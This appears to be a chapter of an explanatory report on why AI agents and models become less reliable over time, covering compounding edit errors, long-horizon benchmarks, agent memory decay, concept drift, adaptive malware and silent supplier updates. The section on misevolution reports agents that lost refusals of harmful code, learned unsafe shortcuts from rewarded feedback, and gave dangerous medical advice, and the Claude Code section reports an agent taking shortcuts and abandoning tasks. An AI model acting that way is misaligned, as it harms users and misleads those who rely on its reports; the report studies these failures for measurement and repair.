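Microsoft, where all three researchers work, later qualified these results in *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. It reports a loss of roughly 19 to 34 per cent over 20 iterations for strong models, consistent with the original results for the five best models, and under 1 per cent on average for Python. Microsoft adds that production systems can reduce such damage with verification loops, specialised tools and better coordination, but doesn't say by how much.

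In the benchmark, Laban and colleagues gave four models a basic *harness*, the software that supplies a model's instructions, tools and memory. This one let the models read and write files and run code. They did worse with the harness, losing about six more percentage points on average than without it. Microsoft cautions that this harness doesn't represent production systems.

#### Is this falling reliability?

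A steady loss of about 1.4 per cent per interaction is enough to produce a 25 per cent loss over 20 interactions, without any decay in the model. If each interaction preserves a constant share q of what remains, then q^20 = 0.75 gives q = 0.986.

The design also rules out decay caused by the model seeing a record of its earlier work, because each edit takes place in a new session. Any change in its reliability would have to come from the state of the document or the mix of edits.

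The published scores let us check whether losses sped up. The projection in the table below assumes that every later round trip preserved the same share as the first. A severe error is a drop of at least 10 points in one round trip. The last two columns give the average chance that a relay with no severe errors so far has one in the next round trip.

| Model | Score after 2 interactions | Score after 20 | Projected score after 20 | Severe-error risk, round trips 1–5 | Severe-error risk, round trips 6–10 |
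|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 72% | 6.0% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 73.1% | 55% | 9.8% | 3.3% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 56% | 10.5% | 4.9% |

Averaged over the three models, the loss per interaction fell from about 2.0 per cent in the first ten interactions to 0.8 per cent in the last ten. Severe errors, which account for more than 80 per cent of all degradation, also became less frequent. When Laban and colleagues extended the test to 100 interactions for four models, documents kept getting worse, but at a decreasing rate.

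This can happen without the models improving with practice, because the benchmark mixes easy documents with hard ones, and the hard ones tend to fail early. Suppose half the documents have a constant 15 per cent risk of a severe error in each round trip and the other half have a constant 1 per cent risk. The average risk among documents that have not yet had a severe error starts at 8 per cent and falls to about 4 per cent by the tenth round trip, although no document's risk has changed. The early loss of hard documents could also hide a moderate rise in risk for individual documents.

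Later edits aren't comparable with earlier ones either. Most documents have fewer than ten edits, so later round trips repeat earlier ones, and repeating an edit does less harm than making a new one. GPT 5.4 finished at 87.1 per cent when it repeated a single edit throughout, compared with 66.9 per cent when it cycled through different edits on the same set of documents.

Some evidence suggests that damage can make later work harder, but it comes only from the most badly damaged cases. In round trips that scored under 20 per cent, earlier errors had made about 8 per cent of the edits impossible by corrupting the document.

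Laban and colleagues also describe the effect of document size as snowballing. For GPT 5.4, each extra 1,000 tokens lowered performance by about 0.7 percentage points after two interactions and 3.6 points after 20. A constant rate of loss would also widen the gap. If performance had fallen by an extra 0.7 per cent on each of ten round trips, the final gap would have been between five and six points, more than the 3.6 observed.

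So the averages show that damage accumulates, but not that models became less reliable. To test whether reliability fell, an experimenter could give a fresh model the same edit twice, once with the original document and once with a copy that had already gone through nine round trips. Reliability has fallen only if the model does more new damage to the copy.

To reset the task, the delegator needs to restore an undamaged version of the document, which means keeping earlier versions and checking each new version before it replaces the old one. Restarting the model would have achieved nothing in this test, since every interaction already began with a fresh session.

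She also shouldn't judge a model by its first few edits. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored 91.5 and 91.1 per cent after two interactions, but finished at 48.3 and 64.1 per cent. These figures will soon be out of date. The version of GPT 5.4 in the test is only 16 months newer than the version of GPT 4o, but its final score was 71.5 per cent, compared with 14.7 per cent for GPT 4o.

### Longer tasks are often different tasks

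In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) compared success on short and long tasks, using ten open-weight models, 396 tasks and 23,392 runs. They sorted the tasks into four groups by how long a person would need, from under five minutes to over two hours, and tried each task three times with each of two harnesses. With the standard harness, the average success rate fell from 76.3 per cent on the shortest tasks to 52.1 per cent on the longest.

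The decline varied greatly with the kind of work. Scores that give credit for partly finished tasks fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. For these tasks, the time a person needs is a poor measure of how much an agent has to do. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, whereas a software task that takes a person just as long needs 15 to 25.

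Eight of the ten models in a study by Khanal and colleagues succeeded on long tasks more often than a constant error rate would predict, although the researchers argue that reliability falls faster than such a rate implies. Their test treats a task in the "long" group as four times the length of a short one. If the error rate is constant, a model that succeeds on short tasks with probability p should therefore succeed on long ones with probability p^4. By this rule, Mistral 24B should succeed on about 30 per cent of long tasks, but it succeeded on 63 per cent. Qwen3 30B does fit the researchers' argument, with a predicted 33 per cent and an observed 22 per cent.

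They also point out that more runs ended before completing the first subtask when tasks were long. For GLM-4.5 Air, the share of such runs rose from 1 per cent on the shortest tasks to 25 per cent on the longest. They take this as a sign that one error leads to another. It could equally mean that long tasks are harder from the start, since these agents failed before finishing any subtask.

This study's closest measure of decay within a run is "meltdown", a sudden rise in the disorder of an agent's tool use. The highest rate for any model was 19 per cent of runs, but a rate per run doesn't show whether the risk grows with each step. The measure can also miss an agent that calls the same tool over and over, because that pattern is orderly.

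*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduces HORIZON, a benchmark that uses a better measure of task length, the smallest number of actions that could complete the task. An agent therefore can't make a task look longer by wasting steps. The benchmark lengthens tasks either by inserting necessary steps or by joining several independent tasks into one. The team collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude models on web, operating-system, database and simulated robot tasks.

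Success fell sharply as tasks grew longer. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to small errors compounding, but that doesn't fully explain their example of a robot agent that may handle single-step tasks reliably and fail completely at three steps. If the agent succeeded 95 per cent of the time on each step and its errors were independent, it would still have an 86 per cent chance of completing all three. Either the steps became harder in combination, or the agent became less reliable as it went on.

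They also used a language model to classify the failures, after checking it against human experts on 40 runs. Planning errors and memory failures, such as forgetting an earlier constraint, dominated in longer tasks. Forgetting is a plausible cause of decay, because an instruction may have less influence on an agent as more text follows it. But longer tasks contain more constraints to forget, so memory failures could make up a larger share even if the agent were no more likely to forget any one constraint.

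An experimenter could test for decay directly by joining independent tasks into long sessions and placing the same small task at the start of some sessions, chosen at random, and at the end of others. If the agent succeeded equally often in both positions, compounding would be enough to explain its failures on long sessions. If it did worse at the end, its reliability would have decayed during the session. A delegator can run the same test on the invoice agent by placing invoices with known answers at random points in its sessions.

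## Why do agents with memory get worse over weeks of use?

Starting a new session clears the context that made an agent less reliable in the old one. But many agents also have a *memory*, a store of notes or past conversations that they carry from one session to the next. The model's parameters may stay the same for months while this memory keeps changing, and a new session does not restore what the memory has lost or distorted.

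An agent with memory writes a fact down, stores it (and perhaps rewrites it), retrieves it when it seems relevant, and uses it in an answer. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) follows facts through these four stages with AgingBench, a benchmark that simulates an assistant's conversations with one user over 50 or 200 sessions.

### One fact over fifty sessions

In session 4 of one simulated history, the user mentions being loyal to a cosmetics brand called VelvetEssence. The user never brings it up again, but later talks about brands that a neighbour, a colleague and an old roommate like. At ten checkpoints in the benchmark, the agent has to answer which cosmetics brand the user is fond of.

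One agent, running on GPT-6 Luna, rewrote a single summary after every session. At session 8, the brand appeared 40 per cent of the way through the summary, which was 340 words long. By session 30, it was 93 per cent of the way through, and the summary had grown to 1,255 words. The software cut off the end of any version that exceeded the word limit. The brand disappeared from the summary between sessions 30 and 35. The agent had answered correctly until then, but afterwards it mostly replied that it didn't know.

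A second agent, running on GPT-4o-mini, kept short notes. It recorded VelvetEssence as a preferred store instead of as a cosmetics brand. From session 12 it answered with the neighbour's brand, although the right name was still in its notes. After session 24, a single update deleted 86 notes and left five. By session 40 the agent was confidently naming the roommate's favourite.

### Four mechanisms

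Zhu and colleagues sort such failures by mechanism into four types, each with its own measure of loss. The examples below use a hypothetical version of the invoice agent that has a memory.

| Mechanism | What goes wrong | Example | Measure of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | Writing or rewriting the memory drops details | "Pay in 30 days, or 60 for imports" becomes "pay in 30 days" | Share of facts missing from memory at session 50 |
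| Interference | Similar entries crowd out the right one | The agent finds the payment terms of a supplier with a similar name | Fall in accuracy from session 8 to session 50 on facts still in memory |
| Revision | The agent doesn't keep up with a change | It uses a supplier's old bank account | Share of changed facts answered with the wrong version at session 50 |
| Maintenance | Work on the agent or its memory removes knowledge | A new model takes over the notes and deletes useful ones | Extra share of stored facts lost after a change of model at session 30 |

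A program generates the histories by planting facts in ordinary conversations about topics such as research, household budgets or software. In the main test, it plants the facts in the first eight sessions and later adds a dozen competing values for each fact, all belonging to other people. These histories have 50 sessions and about 122,000 tokens. A longer set has 200 sessions and about 444,000 tokens. Most questions have a name or a number as the answer, so a program can score the replies against an answer key. Zhu and colleagues rechecked the scoring and found errors in about 0.3 per cent of answers.

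They tested ten memory designs, and the next table shows four of them. *Naive retrieval* stores every exchange word for word and searches for the passages that best match a query. In the *self-managed* design, the model adds, rewrites and deletes notes. A *consolidating* memory keeps the latest session in full and folds older ones into a summary, which may be only about 2 per cent as long as the original. *SimpleMem* extracts short statements from the conversation and plans its searches. Each cell gives the loss in percentage points, with GPT-4o-mini first and GPT-6 Luna second.

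| Memory design | Compression | Interference | Revision | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive retrieval | 0 / 0 | 37 / 37 | 57 / 54 | 0 / 0 |
| Self-managed | 76 / 9 | 17 / 3 | 50 / 6 | −21 / 18 |
| Consolidating | 88 / 97 | 16 / 17 | 19 / 4 | 7 / −1 |
| SimpleMem | 8 / 0 | 29 / 11 | 43 / 9 | 0 / 0 |

Naive retrieval keeps every stored fact, but with GPT-6 Luna its accuracy on those facts falls from about 99 to 62 per cent. This is partly because it also keeps every rival value and outdated version, and these compete for places in the search results. The consolidating memory discards old versions, so it seldom gives an outdated answer, but its tight word limit also makes it lose 88 to 97 per cent of the facts that never changed.

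This conflict explains why no design comes first on all four measures. But it matters much less with a better model. With Claude Haiku 5.5, the self-managed notebook's four losses were 1, 3, 4 and 0 points, and SimpleMem's were 0, 4, 6 and 0. The mechanism a delegator fears most should therefore make little difference to her choice between those two.

Some of the losses in the table aren't decay. The compression figure includes facts that the agent never wrote down. With GPT-6 Luna, the consolidating agent answered only about half the fact questions correctly at session 8, so a test at that point would already have exposed much of the problem. Its interference score is also close to meaningless, because only 3 per cent of the 144 sampled facts were still in memory at session 50 and the final accuracy was therefore calculated from about four facts.

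In the 200-session histories, accuracy fell as a fact changed more often. Naive retrieval with GPT-6 Luna gave the current version of a fact 97 per cent of the time when there had been six versions, but only 32 per cent when there had been thirty, because a single search could no longer return them all. Letting the model read the whole history raised accuracy at thirty versions to 83 per cent. But when asked how many versions there had been, the model with the whole history was right 92 per cent of the time for six versions and only 6 per cent for thirty. Part of that drop is because thirty scattered changes are harder to count than six. An agent that needs this count would do better to keep a running tally.

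### Finding the faulty stage

To find out which stage fails, Zhu and colleagues ask the same question under three conditions:

- A₁ is accuracy with the agent's own memory and search.
- A₂ is accuracy when a perfect search returns every stored item that contains the right value or a rival one.
- A₃ is accuracy when the model instead receives the original passages containing those values.

The model still has to tell the right value from its rivals in every condition. The errors then divide into three parts:

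- retrieval error = A₂ − A₁
- writing error = A₃ − A₂
- use error = 1 − A₃

Suppose the three accuracies are 0.60, 0.85 and 0.98. Of the 40 percentage points of error, 25 come from retrieval, 13 from writing and 2 from use. If writing and retrieval both fail on the same question, the error counts as a writing failure, because a perfect search would not have fixed it. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat the result as a guide to which stage to repair first, not as an exact breakdown of causes.

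In one case, a user said that their budget app, PennyTrack, worked with ZephyrBank, and later that a friend's app, CoinWatch, worked with StarlingBank. When asked at session 50 which bank the user's own app worked with, six of seven memory designs answered StarlingBank. A perfect search corrected the answer for three of them, including naive retrieval, which had found both banks but missed the passages showing that CoinWatch belonged to the friend. The other three needed the original conversation to answer correctly. One of these, Mem0, had stored the name ZephyrBank without a link to PennyTrack, so better search could not have helped.

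The third condition works much like the fresh-copy test in the invoice example. Given only the relevant passages, GPT-6 Luna had a use error of at most 3 per cent at both session 8 and session 50, so the model itself had not got worse. When the same passages were mixed into the material Mem0 normally supplied, the error rose from 4 per cent at session 8 to 20 per cent at session 50. An accumulated memory can therefore make an agent miss evidence it has been given.

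### What a better model can repair

A stronger model improves only the stages of the memory system that the model carries out. In naive retrieval, the model writes a query and reads the results, but a fixed index decides which passages appear. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-6 Luna there raised fact accuracy at session 50 only from 58 to 62 per cent. The same change raised the self-managed notebook's accuracy from 19 to 87 per cent, because the model writes and edits that memory as well as reading it. However, the consolidating memory's accuracy fell from 7 to 2 per cent.

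A newer model does not always maintain a memory better than an older one. Zhu and colleagues had one model build a memory for 30 sessions, then had another maintain it while the original model continued to answer the questions. When Claude Haiku 5.5 took over a consolidating memory from the older Haiku 4.5, 64 per cent more of the stored facts disappeared than in a matching run without the change, because the older model had been keeping more in its summaries. If a model constantly rewrites its memory, the delegator should therefore save a copy before any change of model, including one made by the supplier.

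### Why fluent answers hide the decline

An agent's answer can be just as well written when the agent has found the wrong value. With naive retrieval and GPT-4o-mini, the agent rarely said that it didn't know and increasingly gave a value that belonged to another person. This may be partly because the instructions allowed only a name or a number as an answer.

Zhu and colleagues also hid some questions inside tasks, such as asking the agent to draft an email to "my current nutritionist" rather than asking for the nutritionist's name. Accuracy was lower on these tasks across the memory designs they tested. Most failed replies looked finished, although some left a placeholder for the name, omitted it or used the wrong one. Only a minority asked the user for the missing information, so a delegator who waits for the agent to express doubt will miss most of the decline. Planted questions, like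 the invoices with known answers, can detect it too, preferably if they are hidden in the agent's usual tasks.

It is uncertain how fast this would happen to a real user. The histories are synthetic, and the main test packs the competing material of 200 sessions into 50, which probably speeds up the decline. The tested models are also mostly small. GPT-6 Sol, a stronger model that Zhu and colleagues used to check the questions, answered 99 per cent of them correctly when it read the full 50-session history. If a history is short enough and the cost is acceptable, rereading all of it may be safer than relying on a summary.

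*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports a median of 73 interactions before detectable drift and a 42 per cent fall in task success, but these figures need even more caution because they come from simulated workflows with modelled agent behaviour and synthetic labels. They follow from the simulation's assumptions, so a delegator can't use them to predict when a working agent will need attention.

### Learning from bad examples

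The memories in AgingBench hold facts from a user. An agent may also save its own past work and use it as a guide for similar tasks. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, 2025) tested this with three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer questions about health records, one planned routes for a self-driving car, and one classified attacks on a network. They found that the more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output, a pattern they call *experience-following*. This helps when the stored work is right, but it also leads the agent to repeat stored mistakes in new tasks.

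The health-records agent started with 100 correct examples and ran 2,392 tasks under four policies. It got 16.9 per cent right with no additions to memory and 13.0 per cent when it saved everything. Accuracy rose to 31.4 per cent when it saved only work that a language model approved, and to 38.9 per cent when it saved only work that matched the known answer. The driving agent also did worse when it saved everything, succeeding 32.5 per cent of the time, compared with 40.5 per cent with the fixed memory. For the network agent, the difference was only three tasks out of 1,200.

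To measure how stored errors build up, Xiong and colleagues ran a second version of the driving test, in which the agent retrieved the same examples but saw the correct route in each instead of its own. The gap between the two versions isolates the effect of the agent's mistakes, as the injected errors did in the running-total experiment. When the agent saved everything, or everything the language model approved, this gap widened during the run, so its own errors were making it progressively worse.

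A memory can still be useful when many of its examples are wrong. Under the language-model filter, the health-records agent added about 1,780 examples but answered about 750 questions correctly, so more than half of those examples must have been wrong. Yet it did far better than it did with 100 correct examples. Perhaps a flawed example of a similar task still shows the right general approach.

Deleting bad examples works as a partial reset if the delegator can identify them. Xiong and colleagues removed records that had repeatedly preceded poor results. The network agent improved from 63.3 to 67.7 per cent when they judged results against the known answers, but fell from 60.7 to 53.1 per cent when a language model judged the results, presumably because the model's mistakes led to the deletion of good examples.

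Deleting a faulty rule can also come too late. An agent may turn its experience into general rules, follow a faulty one, and save a record of what it did. If someone later deletes the rule, the agent can infer it again from the record. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call this *error reproduction* in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. They propose keeping the records of past work but writing fresh guidance for each task and discarding it afterwards. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, an agent running on Llama-4-Scout succeeded 54.7 per cent of the time when it discarded its guidance and 26.7 per cent when it kept the guidance. With the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next, the figures were 96.0 and 92.7 per cent.

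These results support discarding the guidance, but they don't prove that errors in old rules lead to errors in new ones. The evidence for that link is only a correlation, and stored rules could do the same harm by misleading the agent directly. The title also overstates the case against memory. Across nine combinations of model and benchmark, agents that stored only rules and summaries averaged 49.0 per cent, while a standard agent with no memory of earlier tasks averaged about 41 per cent. Agents that kept plain records averaged 53.5 per cent, and those that kept records but discarded guidance averaged 59.9 per cent.

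### Bad habits that earn good ratings

An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from work that apparently succeeded. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, call it *misevolution* when a self-improving agent changes in unintended and possibly harmful ways. They found it in agents that retrained their models, built their own tools or reorganised their workflows, as well as in agents that only accumulated memories.

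In one experiment, a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through a set of software problems three times and drew strategies from its attempts. Its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4 per cent to 54.4 per cent when those strategies were in its context, and the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. The experiment compared the strategies only with having no memory, so it doesn't show whether the agent had learned something specifically harmful. A page of ordinary coding advice might also have made it more willing to write whatever it was asked for.

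A second experiment used 40 hand-written cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the agent a history in which a shortcut had earned good feedback, then a new request for which that shortcut was wrong. In one, a medical agent whose past patients had responded well to reassurance advised a user who had been shot to try deep breathing. On average across the tested models, 71.8 per cent of responses were unsafe with the memory, and none were unsafe without it. Because researchers wrote the histories, the experiment shows that agents will follow a misleading record but not how often they would create one.

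Shao and colleagues observed one such habit forming. They simulated 100 rounds of customer service with an agent running on Qwen2.5-72B and gave it ten test requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60, then suddenly became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded from this that refunds please customers. Ten test requests per checkpoint are too few to measure the size of the jump precisely. But if one rewarded mistake can change an agent's behaviour this quickly, fifty good rounds give little assurance about the next ten. Customer ratings won't reveal the problem either, because the refunds earn high scores.

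Telling the agents to treat memories as references rather than rules helped only partly. The coding agent's refusal rate recovered to 66.9 per cent, and unsafe responses in the hand-written cases fell to 51.4 per cent. Erasing the whole memory would reset the agent more completely, but it would also erase everything useful the agent had learned. If the delegator keeps dated copies of the memory and a log of which experiences led to which lessons, she can instead remove the refund episode and the later records and rules based on it.

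## How can a tool get worse when its user has changed nothing?

Suppose the invoice agent keeps no memory, starts a new session for every invoice and receives the same kinds of invoice all year. Repeated use then can't make it less reliable, but its reliability can still fall for other reasons. The government may change a tax rate, so that sums the agent learned to accept are now wrong. Fraudsters may discover which false invoices it lets through. Or the company that supplies the agent may change it.

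The delegator can often tell these causes apart by keeping separate scores for a fixed set of old invoices with known answers and for a sample of each month's invoices that an accountant has checked.

| Outside cause | Score on old invoices | Score on new invoices | Usual pattern over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world changes | Steady | Falls | Gradual, seasonal or sudden |
| Opponents adapt | Steady | Falls, mainly on fraudulent invoices | Falls again after each retraining |
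| The supplier changes the product | Usually falls | Falls | Steps that match release dates |

The agent's work on the old invoices is scored against the old answers, so this test can't detect that the right answers have changed. A steady score is evidence that the agent is the same as before, but not that it is still right about current work.

### The world changes

A model trained on past examples learns how inputs relate to correct answers. *Concept drift* is a change in the data over time that can put this learned relationship out of date. If x is an invoice and y is the right verdict on it, the probability of meeting the pair is

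P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x),

and either factor can change. A change in P(x) alone gives the agent a different mix of work, such as more foreign-currency invoices. A change in P(y | x) gives the same invoice a different right answer. When a sales tax rises from 20 to 21 per cent, an invoice that charges 20 per cent becomes wrong overnight, although its text is the same. Many writers use "concept drift" for both changes, but only the second lowers a fixed model's reliability on the same kind of task.

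Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, measured how prediction errors grow with a model's age, meaning the time since it was last trained. They used 32 datasets: flight delays at 15 US airports, the prices of 11 stocks, waiting times at four hospital outpatient facilities, and the temperature and humidity in Basel. They tested four standard kinds of model on each dataset, from a linear regression to a neural network.

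For each of the 128 pairs of model and dataset, the researchers simulated 20,000 deployments. Each simulation picked a random date, trained the model on the year before it, and tested it after a random delay. The researchers then divided the mean squared error after the delay by the error at the time of training. A result of 1 means no change, and 2 means the error has doubled.

They reported degradation in 91 per cent of the 128 pairs. The study can't support a general law, though many places repeat the figure as one, including Fiddler AI's *91% of ML Models Degrade Over Time*, a blog post from a company that sells monitoring software. Vela and colleagues don't say how much worse a model had to get before they counted it as degraded. Airports and stocks supplied 26 of the 32 datasets, and a storm or a market fall can affect many of those at once, so the 128 results are far from independent.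 All the models predicted numbers, so the figure also doesn't apply directly to language models.

The individual curves are more useful. On one dataset, a neural network stayed accurate for a year and then degraded abruptly, while a linear model stayed accurate throughout. Some models kept the same median error while the spread of their errors widened, which would matter to a delegator who can tolerate small mistakes but not large ones. The errors of others rose and fell over 365 days, so someone who checked only once would see decay at six months but might see none at twelve.

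Vela and colleagues conclude that this "AI aging" is a separate phenomenon, which drift can trigger but not entirely explain. That seems too strong, because a trained model that nobody alters gives the same output for the same input however old it is. If the new data resembled the old in every relevant way, the model's average error would not depend on its age. The data must therefore have changed, even if no plot made it obvious. The comparison does show that the same drift can ruin one model and hardly affect another.

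Retraining on recent data is the natural fix, but it works only if those data still contain a pattern to learn. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle point out in *Tracking Adaptation Time* that accuracy can fall either because a model has failed to adapt or because the data have become harder. To find out which, the delegator can train a second model on recent cases and test both models on the same new cases. If the second model does much better, the first was out of date. If both do badly, retraining is unlikely to help.

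### Opponents adapt

A malware detector can get worse because people who write malware (harmful software) change their programs to get past it. An attacker can often test a new program against a detector before releasing it, and keep altering it until it passes. The programs that reach users are then the ones the detector misses, much as optimising hard against a reward model finds the answers it overrates.

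Researchers can easily miss this decay if they test a detector on shuffled data. Published F1 scores for Android malware detectors have reached 0.99. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of malware that a detector catches and the share of its alarms that are correct. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) argues that two kinds of bias commonly inflate such scores.

The first bias concerns time. A random split can train a detector on apps from 2016 and test it on apps from 2014. It can also put close variants of the same malicious program in both the training and test sets. In real use, the detector has to classify new malware before anyone has labelled an example of it.

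The other bias comes from testing on an unrealistic proportion of malware. Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of malware and wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless apps. If half the test apps are malware, 95 per cent of its alarms are correct and its F1 is 0.95. If a tenth are malware, 68 per cent of its alarms are correct and its F1 is 0.79, although the detector is the same. A firm that moved from the first mix to the second could easily mistake the lower scores for decay.

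Pendlebury and colleagues' framework requires every training app to be older than every test app, and the proportion of malware in the test to be realistic. It then scores the detector in each later period and summarises the results as the *area under time*:

AUT = 1/(N − 1) × Σ (f_k + f_(k+1))/2, summed from k = 1 to N − 1.

Here f_k is the score, such as F1, in the kth of N periods. A detector that scores 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.40 has an AUT of 0.68, as does one that scores 0.68 every time. AUT is useful for comparing detectors over their whole time in service, but a delegator choosing one today needs the score for each period, because the first detector now scores 0.40 and the second still scores 0.68.

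They applied the framework to three detectors and 129,000 apps from a period of more than three years. They also used it to evaluate remedies such as *active learning*, in which people label selected new apps and retrain the detector on them. The selected apps are often those with the least certain classifications, so active learning helps less against malware that the detector classifies as harmless with high confidence. The extended version of the work, *TESSERACT* (2024), reports that detectors may not remain consistent over time even with retraining.

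A test over time doesn't show how much of the decline attackers caused, because harmless apps change too, as developers adopt new features and new versions of Android. To separate the effect of attackers from that of ordinary change, a tester would compare the rise in missed malware with the rise in false alarms on harmless apps, which attackers have less reason to influence.

A detector's everyday record is even less informative than a shuffled test. It includes the malware the detector caught, but it includes missed malware only if someone finds it later. A month without alarms may mean that nobody attacked or that the detector missed every attack. The delegator therefore needs an independent way to find misses, such as later investigating a sample of the apps that passed.

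### The supplier changes the product

Many delegators now rent their components over the internet, and the supplier can change them at any time. If it does so without telling users, the change is a *silent update*. It may be harmless for most users but break one user's work. If the agent keeps a memory, a replacement model may also damage the stored notes, as in the consolidating memory described earlier.

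*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) was an early attempt to measure such changes. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT. In one test, the models had to say whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, and half of them were. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 to 51.1 per cent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2 per cent. In June, GPT-4 called almost every number composite. Its average reply fell from 638 characters to 4, because it no longer wrote out its reasoning when asked to.

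Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) replied that the behaviour had changed but that there was no evidence of lost ability. *The truth about ChatGPT's degrading capabilities* (TechTalks, 2023) reports that the study's first version used only prime numbers. On such a test, a model that always answers "prime" gets full marks and one that always answers "composite" gets none, though neither can tell primes from composites. The later, balanced test answers part of this objection, because the March model scored 84 per cent and would have scored only 50 by always answering "prime".

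Narayanan and Kapoor also criticised the programming test, which failed any code that didn't run exactly as the model returned it. The June models more often added formatting marks around the code, so correct code could fail and a change of format could be mistaken for a loss of ability.

Whether a tool has changed its formatting or lost programming skill matters less to a delegator whose software runs the returned code automatically, because her system has become less reliable either way. She can still use the distinction to choose a fix, since a line of code that strips the formatting marks would solve the first problem but not the second.

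Two snapshots can also exaggerate how much a service usually changes. *ChatLog*, another 2023 project, tracked ChatGPT's answers daily and monthly and, according to Chen and colleagues, found mostly small shifts, below 5 per cent.

#### The dispute over Claude Code

In early 2026, users of Claude Code, a tool in which Anthropic's Claude models read, write and run code, began to complain that it abandoned tasks, ignored instructions and took shortcuts. VentureBeat reported that on 2 April Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group of the chip company AMD, posted an analysis of 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls. She argued that Claude Code was no longer fit for complex engineering.

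The GitHub user benvanik (2026) reports the same counts in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*. Claude read 6.6 files per edit between 30 January and 12 February, and 2.0 between 8 and 23 March. The estimated length of its reasoning had already fallen by about two-thirds in late February.

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on Hacker News that a recent update hid the model's reasoning from users without reducing it, so an analysis of saved logs could mistake hidden reasoning for missing reasoning. He also acknowledged two real changes. Since 9 February, the newest model, Opus 4.6, had set the length of its own reasoning. Since 3 March, its default effort setting had been medium, which Anthropic had announced in a dialog box. One developer replied that they had noticed the new default only when output quality collapsed, and had lost about a day's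 work.

*Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) describes widespread speculation that Anthropic was short of computing power and was saving it in ways that hurt users. Anthropic denied that it degrades its models to cope with demand. But it had tightened usage limits at busy times in late March, which gave users a reason to suspect that it was saving computing power in other ways too.

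Some of the evidence against Anthropic was weak. On 12 April, the company behind the BridgeBench benchmark announced that Opus 4.6's score had dropped from 83.3 to 68.3 per cent. The researcher Paul Calcraft pointed out that the earlier score came from six tasks and the later one from thirty. On the six tasks common to both, the score fell only from 87.6 to 85.4 per cent.

The log analysis had problems too. Its author had greatly increased the number of agents running at once during the same weeks. The report also counts 173 times after 8 March that a script stopped Claude from giving up early or avoiding responsibility, and none before. But the script was probably not running earlier to record any, since according to the report it had been unnecessary in the good period.

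Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) also mentions the possibility that people had grown used to a tool that once seemed magical and now noticed its flaws more. If so, the tool's reliability might not have changed.

#### Anthropic's explanation

On 23 April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three separate changes.

| Change | In force | Work affected | Effect |
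|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sessions left on the default setting | Seemed less intelligent |
| Earlier reasoning deleted on every turn | 26 March to 10 April | Sessions that had been idle for over an hour | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool |
| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Sessions using the new instructions | Worse code |

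Anthropic had lowered the effort setting because Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared to freeze. In its own tests, medium effort made the model slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks. Users could choose high effort again, but most kept the default. Anthropic later called the change the wrong tradeoff and reversed it.

Anthropic made the second change to save time and money. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so on each turn the model can read why it made its previous edits. It also keeps recently processed text in a cache, which makes the next request cheaper. After an hour of inactivity, the cached text is gone and the whole conversation has to be processed again, so Anthropic decided to shorten the conversation at that point by deleting old reasoning.

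The software should have deleted Claude's older reasoning once, but a bug made it do so on every later turn of the session, keeping only the latest block. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, it deleted even the reasoning from the current turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its course. The deletions also stopped the cache from working, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

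Thinking models performed adequately without their earlier reasoning in the running-total experiment, but a programmer who returns to a half-finished change needs to know why the first half was written the way it was.

The third change was an instruction that Anthropic introduced along with a new model, Opus 4.7, which tended to write at length. The instruction limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and to 100 words in its final reply unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no harm. After the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

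#### Why three changes looked like one decline

Each change affected different sessions on different dates, so its effect was smaller and harder to see in the average than for the users affected. Suppose that 90 per cent of tasks succeed at first, that reduced effort lowers the success rate by 3 points in the 80 per cent of sessions that use the default, and that the bug lowers it by 20 points in the 20 per cent of sessions that have been idle. The average falls to 87.6 per cent on 4 March and 83.6 per cent on 26 March, then recovers to 86 per cent on 7 April and 90 per cent on 10 April. A user who sets the effort by hand and never leaves a session idle sees no change, while one whose sessions have been idle sees a sudden drop on 26 March. If people post their complaints days or weeks later, the separate drops look like a gradual decline.

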